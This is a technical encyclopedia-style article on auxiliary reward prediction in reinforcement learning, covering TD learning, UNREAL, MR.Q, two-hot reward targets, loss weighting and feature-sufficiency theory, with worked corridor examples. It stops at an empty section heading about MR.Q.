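# Auxiliary reward prediction in reinforcement learning

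## Reinforcement learning, learned features and side tasks

Auxiliary reward prediction is a technique for training reinforcement-learning agents, programs that learn by trial and error to collect reward. Alongside its main task, the agent's neural network learns to predict the reward the agent is about to receive. The agent usually doesn't use these predictions. Designers add the prediction task because learning it changes the network's internal features, which the agent also uses to choose actions. Two research groups proposed the technique independently in 2016, and new agents still use versions of it.

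### A corridor with one reward

At each step of reinforcement learning, the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the environment returns a new state and a single number, the reward. The agent's policy specifies an action for each state, or a probability for each possible action. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, defines the agent's whole objective as maximising its total reward over the long run.

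One of their examples can be adapted into a small test case, a corridor of five cells labelled A to E. The agent starts in the middle, at C, and moves one cell left or right at each step. The episode (one run from start to finish) ends when the agent steps out past either end. Stepping out past E gives a reward of 1, and every other step gives 0.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some step onwards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay:

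Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

An agent that walks straight from C to the right-hand exit receives rewards of 0, 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, its return is 0.9² = 0.81. The value function V gives the expected return from each state under a given policy, so for an agent that always walks right, V(C) is 0.81, V(D) is 0.9 and V(E) is 1. If the agent instead moves left or right with equal probability and rewards are not discounted, the value of a cell is the probability of leaving on the right, which rises from 1/6 at A to 5/6 at E. A second kind of value function, Q, gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a state and then following the policy. If the agent always walks right after its first step, Q(C, right) is 0.81 and Q(C, left) is about 0.66, because stepping left delays the reward by two steps. An agent that knows Q can act well by taking the action with the highest Q value.

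The agent has to learn these values from experience. It could wait until the episode ends and move each estimate towards the return it actually got. Temporal-difference (TD) learning doesn't wait. After each step it moves the estimate for the state S just left towards the observed reward R plus the discounted estimate for the next state S′:

V(S) ← V(S) + α[R + γV(S′) − V(S)]

The step size α is a small number, and the quantity in brackets is the TD error. Because the target contains an estimate, Sutton and Barto describe the method as learning a guess from a guess. This is usually called bootstrapping.

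Bootstrapping spreads information about the reward slowly through the corridor. Suppose all estimates start at 0, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, and the agent happens to walk straight to the reward several times. The first walk changes only the estimate for E, from 0 to 0.1. On the second walk, the estimate for D rises to 0.009, since its target is now 0.9 × 0.1. The estimate for C, where every episode begins, doesn't change until the third walk. Methods that add up several real rewards before they bootstrap shorten this delay, but it grows again in a longer corridor.

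### Encoder, heads and the trouble with reward

A table with one number per cell works for five cells, but not for an agent that sees the corridor through a camera, because the camera will almost never produce exactly the same picture twice. Such an agent needs a function that turns pictures into something more compact. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) defines an encoder φ that maps an observation o to a vector x = φ(o). The numbers in x are the features, or representation. A policy network then computes the action from x instead of the raw picture, and a value network does the same for the value. When a single picture leaves out part of the state, such as what lies behind the agent, the encoder usually has to combine several past observations.

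In many agents, the policy and value networks are small output layers, called heads, on top of one large encoder. Each head has a loss, a number that is lower when the head's output is closer to its target. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to lower these losses, including the weights in the encoder. The encoder has no training target of its own, so it learns only from the heads' losses.

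When those losses depend on reward alone, the encoder has little information to learn from. Reward is only one number per step, while a picture contains thousands. In many tasks reward is also sparse, meaning zero at almost every step, and it often arrives long after the action that earned it. For example, until the corridor agent with a camera first moves past E by chance, every reward is 0, so a value head that outputs 0 everywhere has no error to correct. The encoder then receives no gradient from the value loss, however many pictures the agent has seen.

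In *Loss is its own Reward*, Shelhamer, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2016) call reward a "difficult and impoverished signal" and support this with an experiment on Atari video games. They trained agents in the ordinary way, destroyed the policy and value outputs, kept the rest of the network, and trained again. The agents recovered far faster than they had first learned. Shelhamer and colleagues conclude that learning the representation is the bottleneck. This seems broadly right but slightly overstated, because the remaining layers came from agents that had already found the rewards, so they also preserved some of what the agents had learned by exploring.

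Another complaint is that, under sparse reward, the representation tends to capture only what predicts return (*State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives the example of an agent that may discard information about its teammates because that information does not directly affect its own reward. Both papers present this as a reason for their methods, not as a measured result. The concern makes more sense early in training, when the agent has seen too little reward for its losses to separate useful details from useless ones. Otherwise, for one fixed task, discarding what doesn't affect the return seems harmless or even desirable.

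### Auxiliary tasks and reward prediction

An auxiliary task supplies the encoder with more gradient. Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal (2020), in *Work in Progress*, define it as a task whose sole purpose is to help drive representation learning by providing additional gradients. In practice the designer attaches one more head to the encoder, gives it a target that the agent can read off its own experience, and adds its loss to the main one:

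L = L(main) + λ · L(auxiliary)

The loss weight λ sets how strongly the side task affects the shared features. After training, the designer can remove the extra head without changing the agent's actions.

Sutton and Barto explain why this might work. A side task may need some of the same features as the main task but be easier, with less delay between an action and its result. The agent can then learn those features early on the side task and reuse them on the main task. Sutton and Barto add that there is "no necessary reason why this has to be true", and Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal note that auxiliary tasks have hindered agents as well as helped them.

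In auxiliary reward prediction the target is an upcoming reward, usually that of the very next step. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, compare it to learning a value function with γ = 0, where everything after the next reward counts for nothing. For the agent that always walks right, the two sets of targets look like this:

| Cell | A | B | C | D | E |
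|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value, γ = 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1 |

The reward targets are easier to learn from because the correct answer arrives one step later and contains no estimate. Learning therefore requires no bootstrapping and doesn't have to wait for values to propagate back from E. Shelhamer and colleagues argue that this makes the gradient less noisy than that of a value loss, since it is free of bootstrapping error and of the randomness in the policy. It is always free of bootstrapping error and of the randomness of later steps, but the policy's choice of the current action can still add noise if the predictor isn't given that action. For example, an agent that tosses a coin at E receives 1 half the time and 0 half the time, and a predictor that is given only the cell can't predict which reward will come.

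The reward targets also contain less information. A network could treat A, B, C and D as identical and still predict the next reward perfectly, but it would have no way to tell how far away the exit is. Reward prediction also doesn't help the agent find its first reward, because until then the targets are all 0. RBC Borealis, the research institute of the Royal Bank of Canada, makes this point with the game Pommerman, where an episode can last 800 steps and only the last step brings a nonzero reward. Gathering enough rewarded examples to train the predictor would take many episodes, even though the predictor was added to reduce the number of episodes needed.

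Papers often use these terms more loosely. *Predictive Auxiliary Learning for Belief-based Multi-Agent Systems* has a "reward prediction" head that estimates each agent's discounted future reward, which is value prediction under the definitions above.

A reward model also outputs a predicted reward, but its predictions directly affect behaviour. In model-based reinforcement learning, the agent learns a model of its environment, which may predict the next state and the next reward, and uses it to compare the likely results of different courses of action before trying any of them. In other settings, a learned reward model replaces the environment's reward. Chatbot developers, for instance, train one network on people's judgements of answers and then train the chatbot to score well by that network. A wrong prediction can lead the planner to pick a worse action or train the chatbot to satisfy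 a faulty score. An auxiliary head's errors can affect actions only through the shared features, so Jaderberg and colleagues could train their predictor on a sample that deliberately overrepresented rewarding moments, while the value function and the policy learned from unskewed experience.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers used extra outputs to help train networks before deep reinforcement learning existed. RBC Borealis traces them to Suddarth and Kergosien, who called them hints in 1990 and showed that they could remove local minima, where gradient descent gets stuck, from a very small network. Within reinforcement learning, Jaderberg and colleagues point to work by Lin and Mitchell in 1992 and by Li and colleagues in 2015 as signs that learning a model of the environment as a side task could improve an agent, but nobody had yet made this work in visually rich environments.

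The practice of predicting many signals at once comes from *Horde* (Sutton, Modayil and colleagues, 2011). It ran a large number of small learners, called demons, in parallel on a mobile robot with sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and more. Each demon learned a general value function. An ordinary value function predicts the sum of future rewards under a policy. In a general value function, the designer can replace the reward with any other signal, and can also choose the policy and when the sum stops. Sutton and Barto later called this signal a cumulant. For example, if the signal is 1 for every move in a board game, the value function predicts how many moves remain.

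RBC Borealis credits Horde with the first use of supplementary cost functions in reinforcement learning. Horde's predictions are fairly seen as a precursor of later auxiliary predictions, but its demons did not shape the features they used. Each demon learned its own weights on top of a fixed feature vector, which came from tile coding, a hand-designed way of sorting sensor readings into overlapping bins.

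The two 2016 proposals connected the predictions to a learned encoder. Jaderberg and colleagues, at DeepMind, built an agent called UNREAL that predicts the next reward while also learning to change the pixels in its view and doing extra value learning on stored experience. Shelhamer and colleagues combined reward prediction with tasks about the environment's dynamics, such as working out which action led from one observation to the next, and credited Jaderberg and colleagues with independently arriving at the same reward task. Both groups predicted only whether the reward would be positive, negative or zero. UNREAL trains on the side tasks and the main reinforcement learning task together, whereas Shelhamer and colleagues first used the side tasks to train an encoder before reinforcement learning, then also tried joint training.

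### Lower loss and higher reward

Shelhamer and colleagues expected accuracy at predicting reward to "closely mirror the degree of policy improvement", but the method doesn't guarantee this. Gradient descent lowers losses, while people judge the agent by the reward it collects. This gap, the loss–reward mismatch, exists even without a side task. OpenAI warns in its course *Spinning Up* that the loss in policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly, doesn't measure performance, and that lowering it on a given batch of data doesn't guarantee a better expected return. An auxiliary loss is even less directly tied to performance, because it doesn't include the agent's choice of action. In the corridor, an agent that always walks left never sees a reward. Its reward predictor learns to output 0, which is always correct, so its loss reaches zero even though the agent earns no reward.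 A side task that helps at first also may not keep helping. In *Joint Training of Multi-Token Prediction in Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Coefficient Calibration* (2026), an auxiliary prediction loss lifted a language model slightly above its baseline early in training but left it well below by the end.

Sherstan and Hernandez-Leal distinguish two ways that lowering the extra loss could help an agent earn reward. The side task may lead the network to learn the same features it would have found anyway, only sooner, or it may lead to different and possibly better ones. These two cases ought to look different in experiments. If the features are the same, an agent without the side task should catch up given enough training, so the side task only saves time. If the features are different, the gap in reward can remain however long both agents train.

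## How reward and value prediction are added to an agent

### The reward task in UNREAL

DeepMind's 2016 agent UNREAL extends A3C, a then-standard method in which many copies of an agent play in parallel and train one shared policy and value function. At each step, a convolutional network turns an 84 × 84 colour image into 256 numbers. An LSTM network combines these with the last action, the last reward and its memory of earlier steps. The LSTM's output goes to the policy head and the value head.

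For the reward task, Jaderberg and colleagues take three consecutive frames from the agent's stored experience and run each one through the convolutional network that the agent uses to act, bypassing the LSTM. The three outputs are joined into one vector of 768 numbers. This vector passes through a separate head, which has a layer of 128 units and a final layer with three outputs, the probabilities that the next reward will be negative, zero or positive. The loss is the cross-entropy, which for one sample is −ln p, where p is the head's probability for the class that occurred. Its gradient updates both the head and the convolutional network.

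Jaderberg and colleagues deliberately left the memory out of the reward-prediction head. They kept the task simple, predicting only the next reward from the last few frames, so that it would quickly train the part of the network that recognises things in images. This setup leaves out some information. In Labyrinth, the 3D maze game they used, an apple is worth 1 and the goal is worth 10, but both count as "positive". The head also doesn't receive the agent's next action, so it can't predict whether an agent standing in front of an apple will take it or turn away.

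The complete agent minimises one combined loss:

L(UNREAL) = L(A3C) + λ(VR) · L(VR) + λ(PC) · Σ L(PC) + λ(RP) · L(RP)

| Loss | What it trains | Data | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | The policy and the value function | Current experience, in order | 1 |
| Value replay (VR) | The same value function, a second time | Stored experience, not skewed towards rewards | 1 |
| Pixel control (PC) | 400 small value functions, each for changing one patch of the picture | Stored experience | 0.01–0.1 in Labyrinth, 0.0001–0.01 in Atari |
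| Reward prediction (RP) | The three-class reward head | Stored experience, half of it just before a reward | 1 |

Value replay trains the agent's existing value function again on 20-step sequences from memory, so it needs no extra head. The sequences start at random points, which varies where the real rewards end and the bootstrapped estimate begins. The memory holds only the latest 2,000 steps, and the auxiliary tasks run every 20 steps, whenever the main agent updates.

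### Why half the samples precede a reward

Suppose that one frame in 500 precedes a positive reward and all the others precede a reward of zero. A head could ignore the picture and always output the base rate, a 0.2% chance of reward. Its average loss would be

−0.002 · ln 0.002 − 0.998 · ln 0.998 ≈ 0.014

in nats, the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms. Even a perfect head could lower the loss by only 0.014 per sample, so the encoder has almost nothing to gain from features that recognise an approaching reward. The useful samples are also rare. If the agent draws one sequence per update, a rewarded one turns up about once in 500 updates, or every 10,000 steps of play.

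UNREAL therefore splits its memory into frames that precede a nonzero reward and frames that don't, and draws equally from both. A prediction head that ignores the image can now do no better than give each outcome a probability of 50%, for a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 nats. This leaves 48 times as much loss to reduce as there was without balanced sampling, and half of the updates now use a rewarded sequence.

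Balanced sampling could also lead the network to memorise the rewarded frames instead of learning what they have in common. In this example, a memory of 2,000 steps contains about four rewarded frames, and each is sampled about 500 times as often as an ordinary frame. The memory continually replaces its contents, which should reduce this risk.

A head trained this way also badly overestimates the chance of reward. If it outputs 90% for some picture, its odds are 9 to 1, but the odds in ordinary play are 499 times lower, so the real chance is about 1.8%. This error has no direct effect in UNREAL because nothing uses the head's output. *Learning When to Think* (2026) similarly proves that, for an agent with auxiliary value outputs, replacing those outputs with arbitrary functions after training changes neither the agent's action probabilities nor its expected return if everything else stays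 fixed. The paper adds that changing the targets during training is different because it can change the shared features.

The value function needs more care because the policy's updates depend on it. If UNREAL trained it on balanced samples, a state that leads to a reward once in 500 visits could appear to do so every second time. Value replay therefore doesn't favour rewarded frames. The skewed sampling for reward prediction leaves the policy and value function unbiased in the sense that their own training data stay representative. Their features do shift towards whatever precedes a reward, which is the purpose of the task, but in a small network that could leave less capacity for other features the value function needs.

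### MR.Q predicts several steps ahead

Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) introduced MR.Q (Model-based Representations for Q-learning) in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted one agent that could handle both simulated robots and Atari games without retuning. They hypothesized that agents with a learned model of the environment benefit mainly from the features the model produces, so MR.Q learns such a model but never plans with it.

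MR.Q has two encoders and a simple linear layer for predictions:

- The state encoder f turns an observation s into features z(s), 512 numbers that the policy uses.
- The state–action encoder g combines z(s) with an action a into another 512 numbers, z(s,a), which the value function uses.
- The linear layer m computes three predictions from z(s,a): the next reward, the features of the next state, and whether the episode ends.

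Because the action is an input, the agent's choice of action no longer adds noise to the reward target.

Training uses stored sequences of five steps. The state encoder processes only the first observation. Then g and m predict the first reward and the next features, given the action the agent took. Those predicted features go back into g together with the second action. This process, called unrolling, runs for five rounds in total.

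In the corridor, unrolling forces the features to contain information about distance. If the agent starts at C and walks right, the model has to predict rewards of 0, 0 and 1 from one picture of C and the three actions. From B, the same actions bring 0, 0 and 0, so B and C need different features, although a one-step reward predictor could treat them as identical. MR.Q unrolls for five steps, but four are enough to separate all five cells. An agent that walks right collects the reward on the first step from E, the second from D, the third from C and the fourth from B, while from A it receives only zeros in those four steps.

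The encoder's loss adds up three errors over the five steps:

L(encoder) = Σ [0.1 · L(reward) + 1 · L(dynamics) + 0.1 · L(termination)]

The dynamics loss is the squared difference between the predicted features and the features of the actual next observation. An older copy of the encoder, refreshed every 250 steps, computes the target features so that they don't change with every update. The termination loss is the squared error between the prediction and a 1 or 0 label for whether the episode ended, and its weight stays at zero until the agent has seen an episode end. Fujimoto and colleagues chose reward and dynamics as targets because features that predict both linearly also support a linear value function.

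MR.Q draws a step from memory more often when the value function's TD error on that step was large, rather than splitting its memory into rewarded and unrewarded frames. An unexpected reward usually causes a large TD error, so this probably has some of the same effect as balanced replay, at least until the value function predicts that reward well.

Several agents from 2026 keep the design with modest changes. *Unifying Model-Free Efficiency and Model-Based Representations via Latent Dynamics* (Acharjee and Ravindran, 2026) uses nearly the same encoders and the same three losses. *Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Obando-Ceron, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains one MR.Q agent on many tasks at once and gives it a written instruction for each task along with the observation.

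In *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026) present DR.Q, an agent that keeps the reward and dynamics losses but drops the termination loss, which they found made no difference. They also prove that bringing predicted and actual features closer together doesn't necessarily make one more informative about the other. DR.Q therefore adds a loss that is low only when each prediction is closer to its own next state than to the others in the batch.

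If an encoder produced the same vector for every state, the dynamics loss would be 0, its best possible value. The extra loss would be ln N for a batch of N samples, or about 5.5 for a batch of 256, because each prediction would match every target in the batch equally well. The reward loss also discourages this collapse, but not while every reward is zero.

### Turning a reward into a two-hot target

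UNREAL's three classes lose the size of the reward. Regression, where the head outputs one number and the loss is its squared error, keeps the size but makes the loss depend heavily on it. If the head starts by outputting 0, the apple in Labyrinth, worth 1 point, gives a squared error of 1, and the goal, worth 10, gives 100. The goal's gradient is ten times as large, so a designer who picked λ for one game would have to change it for a game that counts points in thousands.

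MR.Q uses classification but keeps the size. It has 65 fixed values, called bins, and the head outputs a probability for each. The bins lie close together near zero and far apart for large rewards. To place them, Fujimoto and colleagues take 65 evenly spaced numbers x from −10 to 10 and apply

symexp(x) = sign(x) · (exp(|x|) − 1)

which stretches the range to about ±22,000. (The formula in their paper lacks the absolute value, and taken literally it would send −10 to almost +1. Acharjee and Ravindran print it correctly.)

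A reward usually falls between two bins, and two-hot encoding divides the target probability between them. For example, here is how to encode a reward of 1:

1. The evenly spaced numbers are 20/64 = 0.3125 apart. Two of them are 0.625 and 0.9375.
2. symexp turns these into 0.868 and 1.554, the bins on either side of 1.
3. The upper bin gets (1 − 0.868) / (1.554 − 0.868) ≈ 0.19, and the lower bin gets the remaining 0.81.
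4. To read the number back, multiply each bin by its probability and add: 0.81 × 0.868 + 0.19 × 1.554 ≈ 1.

The other 63 bins get probability 0. A reward of exactly 0 falls on the middle bin, which gets all the probability. The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the head's output, so a reward of 10 no longer produces a far larger error than a reward of 1.

The encoding can also represent random rewards. If the reward at the end of the corridor is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the best prediction puts probability 0.5 on the zero bin and splits the other 0.5 between the two bins around 1. Its average is 0.5, the same as in regression, but it also shows the two possible outcomes.

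The loss also becomes harder to interpret. When the reward is certain to be 1, a perfect prediction still has a cross-entropy of about 0.49 because the target is split over two bins, while a perfect prediction of 0 has a loss of 0. An agent that starts finding more rewards can therefore show a higher reward loss even when its predictions are perfect.

*Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) objects that sorting a number into bins loses its exact place within the bin. This is true of targets that put all the probability on one bin, but not of two-hot targets, because the split records the exact place. A more serious objection is that two-hot targets did worse than plain squared error when *Stop Regressing* (2024) compared ways of training value functions. Classification did better with HL-Gauss, which spreads the target over several neighbouring bins in a bell curve. *Start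 Classifying* (2026) describes the same method for value functions that help to train language models.

Those experiments concern values, and it isn't clear that their results apply to rewards. Spreading a value target over several bins may help because the target includes the network's own changing estimate, whereas a reward is known exactly. Fujimoto and colleagues report that two-hot classification of rewards worked better than squared error when rewards were sparse, with most of the benefit on Atari. Two-hot classification seems like a sensible default for an agent that has to work across many reward scales. For one familiar task with rewards of similar size, squared error may do just as well.

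### Which quantity to predict

The next reward is the least noisy target, but as in the corridor example, predicting it doesn't require features that distinguish among states two or more steps from a reward.

An agent can also predict the discounted sum of its next few rewards, which includes rewards beyond the next step. For the agent that always walks right, with γ = 0.9, the sum over the next three rewards is 0 at A and B, 0.81 at C, 0.90 at D and 1 at E. This target still needs no bootstrapping, but it depends on the agent's next few actions, so it changes as the policy changes. MR.Q avoids this by predicting each reward separately and taking the actions the agent actually took as inputs, but it needs a dynamics model that stays accurate for several steps.

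The full value is different in every cell, and the agent ultimately needs it. However, the main value loss already trains the agent on this target, including its bootstrapping error and its dependence on the policy. Predicting it again, as UNREAL's value replay does, helps the agent learn more from the same experience but adds no new kind of information.

A designer can also train an extra head on the final outcome. *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness* (2026) does this with patient records, using a head that predicts a patient's risk after the 72-hour window in which the agent makes decisions. The paper argues, from a simplified sketch of the gradients, that this head gives the encoder a shorter and less noisy training signal than bootstrapped values do. The signal is certainly shorter, since the gradient goes straight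 from a recorded label to the encoder, but whether it is less noisy depends on the task. If an outcome depends on many later decisions and a lot of luck, a single label can be noisier than a bootstrapped estimate, which averages over many episodes.

An agent can also predict the advantage, the amount by which an action's expected return exceeds the state's average. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) adds an auxiliary advantage head to the policy network and trains the value function in a separate network. Its reasoning is that predicting returns precisely requires task-specific features, and a policy that shares those features may fail on new tasks. The advantage head still trains the policy's encoder to represent which actions matter, but the encoder doesn't have to represent how good the whole situation is.

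### Which losses train the encoder

UNREAL trains the policy, the value function and all the side tasks jointly, using gradients from each to update the same convolutional network. This allows the main task to shape the features directly. If the policy requires information that the side tasks don't, its own gradient can add that information to the features. However, gradients from the different losses can conflict, and the value function has to learn from features that keep changing.

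MR.Q blocks the gradients from the policy and value function, so that only the three predictions train its encoders. A stop-gradient does this by passing values forward but no gradients backward. MR.Q also updates its encoders only every 250 steps, which keeps the features fixed between updates while the value function and policy learn. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) uses the same kind of block for stability, but its encoders predict only the next state's features. *Beyond Isolation* (2026) adopts MR.Q's encoder training and periodic updates.

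The main argument for this separation is that reward targets come from the environment, whereas value targets shift as the agent learns. Ma, Li and colleagues (2025) report results consistent with this argument in *Module-Specific Training Strategies for Effective Network Scaling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. When they enlarged the parts of MR.Q one at a time, a well-designed encoder kept improving with ordinary training, while the value network got worse in most designs.

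The separation also carries a risk that joint training doesn't. In UNREAL the reward head supplements the main losses, but in MR.Q the encoder learns only from the predictions. If a detail isn't needed for those predictions, the features may lack it, and neither the policy nor the value function can recover it. It is hard to say how much the separation itself helps, because the design study by Fujimoto and colleagues includes a version whose encoder learns from the value loss alone, but none that combines the value loss with the three predictions.

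Training the encoder completely before reinforcement learning, as Shelhamer and colleagues did at first, separates the two even further. The features then stay fixed while the policy learns, but they reflect only the states in the early data. If the agent later reaches a new part of its environment, it must use features that were not trained on that part.

A designer can also put the stop-gradient on the value side. In *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026), the value function reads the policy's features but sends no gradient back, so only the policy loss trains the encoder. The stated reason is that value gradients are known to destabilise training when an agent learns only from its current experience. This protects the policy, but value prediction no longer shapes the features. A reward head behind the same stop-gradient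 would only measure what the features already contain, whatever its loss weight.

*Relational Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in High-Speed Railway Markets* (2026) makes a small direct comparison between training the shared features with both the policy and value losses and training them with the value loss alone. Blocking the policy's gradient to these features made each agent's revenue rise more steadily during training in both of the paper's scenarios, but the final policy was better in one scenario and worse in the other. This suggests that steadier learning isn't a reliable sign of a better agent.

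### Loss weights, and a robot that folds clothes

A loss weight is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the loss it multiplies. A reward head that starts by spreading its probability evenly has an initial cross-entropy of ln 3 ≈ 1.1 for UNREAL's three classes and ln 65 ≈ 4.2 for MR.Q's 65 bins. MR.Q's dynamics loss is a squared error over hundreds of features and has a different scale again. Its weights of 0.1 for reward and 1 for dynamics therefore don't mean that reward matters a tenth as much as dynamics. Scale also affected UNREAL's pixel-control weight, which Jaderberg and colleagues chose from a lower range for Atari because the amount of pixel change differs so much between games.

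In UNREAL, the weight balances the reward loss against the policy and value losses, which train the same features, whereas in MR.Q the weights only balance the predictions against each other. Multiplying all three of MR.Q's weights by ten would change very little, because the optimiser rescales each gradient by its recent size. This may be one reason why MR.Q's defaults work well on new tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft Attitude Control During Atmospheric Re-Entry* (2026) used them unchanged, and even setting the reward weight or the dynamics weight to zero made little difference on that task, where the reward is informative at every step.

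With joint training, a cautious designer keeps the side losses small. Larchenko (2026), in *Learning to Fold*, describes a system that came first of 62 teams in the simulation round of the LeHome Challenge, a contest in which two robot arms fold clothes. It starts from a large pretrained network that turns camera images into arm movements. Larchenko added several small heads that read the network's features, including these two:

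- The success head predicts the probability that the current attempt will end in a correct fold. Its target is the final outcome, 1 or 0, and its loss weight is 0.05.
- The completion head predicts what fraction of the episode has passed. It learns only from successful attempts, and its loss weight is 0.02.

There is no stop-gradient between the heads and the main network, so both predictions shape the features that produce the arm movements. Larchenko relies on small loss weights to stop the predictions from dominating, compared with a weight of 1 for the movement loss. Larchenko froze the part of the network that first processes the images, so the gradients don't reach it. The heads also overfitted badly, so Larchenko used extra weight decay, a penalty on large network weights.

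Unlike UNREAL's reward head, these heads also have a use outside training. The success head is the system's value function. Together, the two predictions help to estimate which movements turned out better than expected, and training samples those moments more often. It draws a moment with the highest advantage score about 55 times as often as one with the lowest. If the heads learned from that sample without correction, they would become too optimistic, and their errors would feed back into the choice of training data.

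Larchenko corrects for this with importance weights, so the more often the sampler picks a sample, the less it counts in the heads' losses. The movement loss does not use these weights, because the sampling is meant to favour good movements. UNREAL could go without a correction for its skewed sampling only because nothing depended on the predictions.

Larchenko makes one exception, counting the last 20 frames of a successful attempt 20 times as much in the success loss. An attempt ends as soon as it succeeds, while one that stalls just short of success can continue for a long time and produce many nearly identical frames labelled as failures. Without the extra weight, the predicted chance of success dropped sharply just before the robot succeeded.

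The system also has a set of heads used only to shape features. These heads predict what success, completion, and the distances between pairs of key points on the garment will be 30 frames ahead, with each distance divided by the contest's threshold for a correct fold. Each prediction has a weight of 0.01, and Larchenko removes these heads before the robot acts. It is unknown whether any of these gradients improved the folding, because Larchenko built the system under competition pressure and ran few controlled comparisons.

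## Theory: which features reward and value prediction require

If a prediction head is accurate, its input features must contain enough information to make that prediction, regardless of how training produced them. Identifying this information shows which auxiliary tasks could support a good value function and which could leave out information it needs.

### The span condition

The last step of a value head is usually linear. It multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results:

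V(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

*Linear Feature Encoding for Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Parr and colleagues) treats a deep network as an encoder that produces features, followed by a linear head that approximates the value function V from them. The span of the features is the set of functions the head can produce by varying its weights. The head can express V exactly only if V lies in that span.

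For an agent that always walks right, the last four cells of the earlier corridor, B to E, have values 0.729, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 with γ = 0.9. As before, a reward predictor can treat B, C and D as identical, for example by using a single feature that is 1 at E and 0 elsewhere. Any value head, even a larger, non-linear one, must then give those three cells the same value because its input is identical in all three. The best compromise is the average of their true values, 0.813, which is 0.084 too high for B and 0.087 too low for D.

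A non-linear head helps when the features distinguish the states but the values are not a linear function of the features. Suppose the only feature is the cell's position, from 1 to 4. The values curve slightly upwards, so the best straight line misses each of them by about 0.005, while a non-linear head can fit them exactly. A non-linear head can do this whenever states with different values have different features.

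### Equal values, different actions

Features that predict value perfectly can still lack the information needed to choose actions. Suppose the full five-cell corridor gives a reward of 1 at both ends, and V is the value of acting optimally.

| Cell | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Best action | left | left | either | right | right |

An encoder trained only to predict V can merge A with E and B with D. A policy that reads the merged features can't go left in B and right in D. If a reward predictor also receives the action, its features must separate A from E, because stepping left is rewarded in A but not in E. The features can still merge B with D, because no single step from either state is rewarded.

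Predicting Q for every action separates B and D, because Q(B, left) is 0.9 and Q(B, right) is 0.729, while in D the two values are swapped. In UNREAL, the policy loss can also make the features separate these states.

*Bridging State and History Representations* (Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2024) arranges such conditions in a hierarchy. Features that determine the optimal Q also determine an optimal policy, but the reverse need not hold. Features that predict both the expected reward and the distribution of the next features, for every action, determine the optimal Q. In the corridor with two exits, features must distinguish all five cells to support both predictions. For example, B and D need different features because stepping left leads from B to A but from D to C, and predicting reward already requires different features for A and C.

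Neither prediction is enough alone. For example, constant features would make next-feature prediction trivially perfect. Some popular objectives that maximise mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, can also fall short. In *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) found that two of these objectives can yield features that are insufficient for the optimal policy, even under mild assumptions about the environment.

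### From reward and next features to value

For a fixed policy, a short derivation shows why reward and next features are enough. Write φ(s) as a row of k numbers and assume that both predictions are exact and linear:

- The expected next reward is φ(s)w_r, where w_r is a column of k weights.
- The expected features of the next state are φ(s)W, where W is a k × k matrix.

The expected reward one step later is then φ(s)Ww_r, because W moves the features forward one step and w_r reads off the reward. Two steps later it is φ(s)W²w_r, and so on. Adding these up with discounts gives

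V(s) = φ(s)(w_r + γWw_r + γ²W²w_r + …) = φ(s)(I − γW)⁻¹w_r

So the value is linear in the same features, with weights w = (I − γW)⁻¹w_r. Parr, Li and colleagues (2008) derive this formula in *An Analysis of Linear Models, Linear Value-Function Approximation, and Feature Selection* and prove that the weights exist when W predicts the next features exactly, γ is below 1, and no feature is a linear combination of the others.

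In the four-cell corridor, one feature is 1 at E. Its value on the next step is 1 if the agent is now at D, and no multiple of the feature gives that pattern, so the encoder needs a second feature that is 1 at D. Predicting that feature requires one for C, which requires one for B. The four features mean "reward now", "reward in one step", "in two steps" and "in three steps", and the formula gives them weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. Predicting the next features therefore makes the encoder represent distance to the reward, which reward prediction alone did not require.

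These conditions are sufficient but not necessary for a perfect value function. Parr and colleagues point out that a single feature equal to V is also enough, although it usually predicts neither the reward nor its own next value. In the corridor, the best linear reward prediction from this feature is about V/3. That gives 0.24 at B, where the true reward is 0, and 0.33 at E, where it is 1.

The value still comes out right because the errors cancel. Parr and colleagues prove that

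Bellman error = reward error + γ · (next-feature error) · w

where the Bellman error is the gap between a state's estimated value and the expected reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. At B, the reward prediction is 0.243 too high. The next feature is really 0.81, but the best linear prediction is 0.54, which is 0.27 too low. Multiplied by 0.9, this exactly offsets the reward error. A badly performing linear reward head therefore doesn't prove that the features are bad for value.

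Parr and colleagues also prove that, for a fixed set of features, linear TD learning and a linear model of reward and next features lead to the same value function. In this setting, adding the model's predictions gains nothing except possibly better data efficiency. Auxiliary predictions can therefore improve the value function only by changing the features.

### What MR.Q gives up

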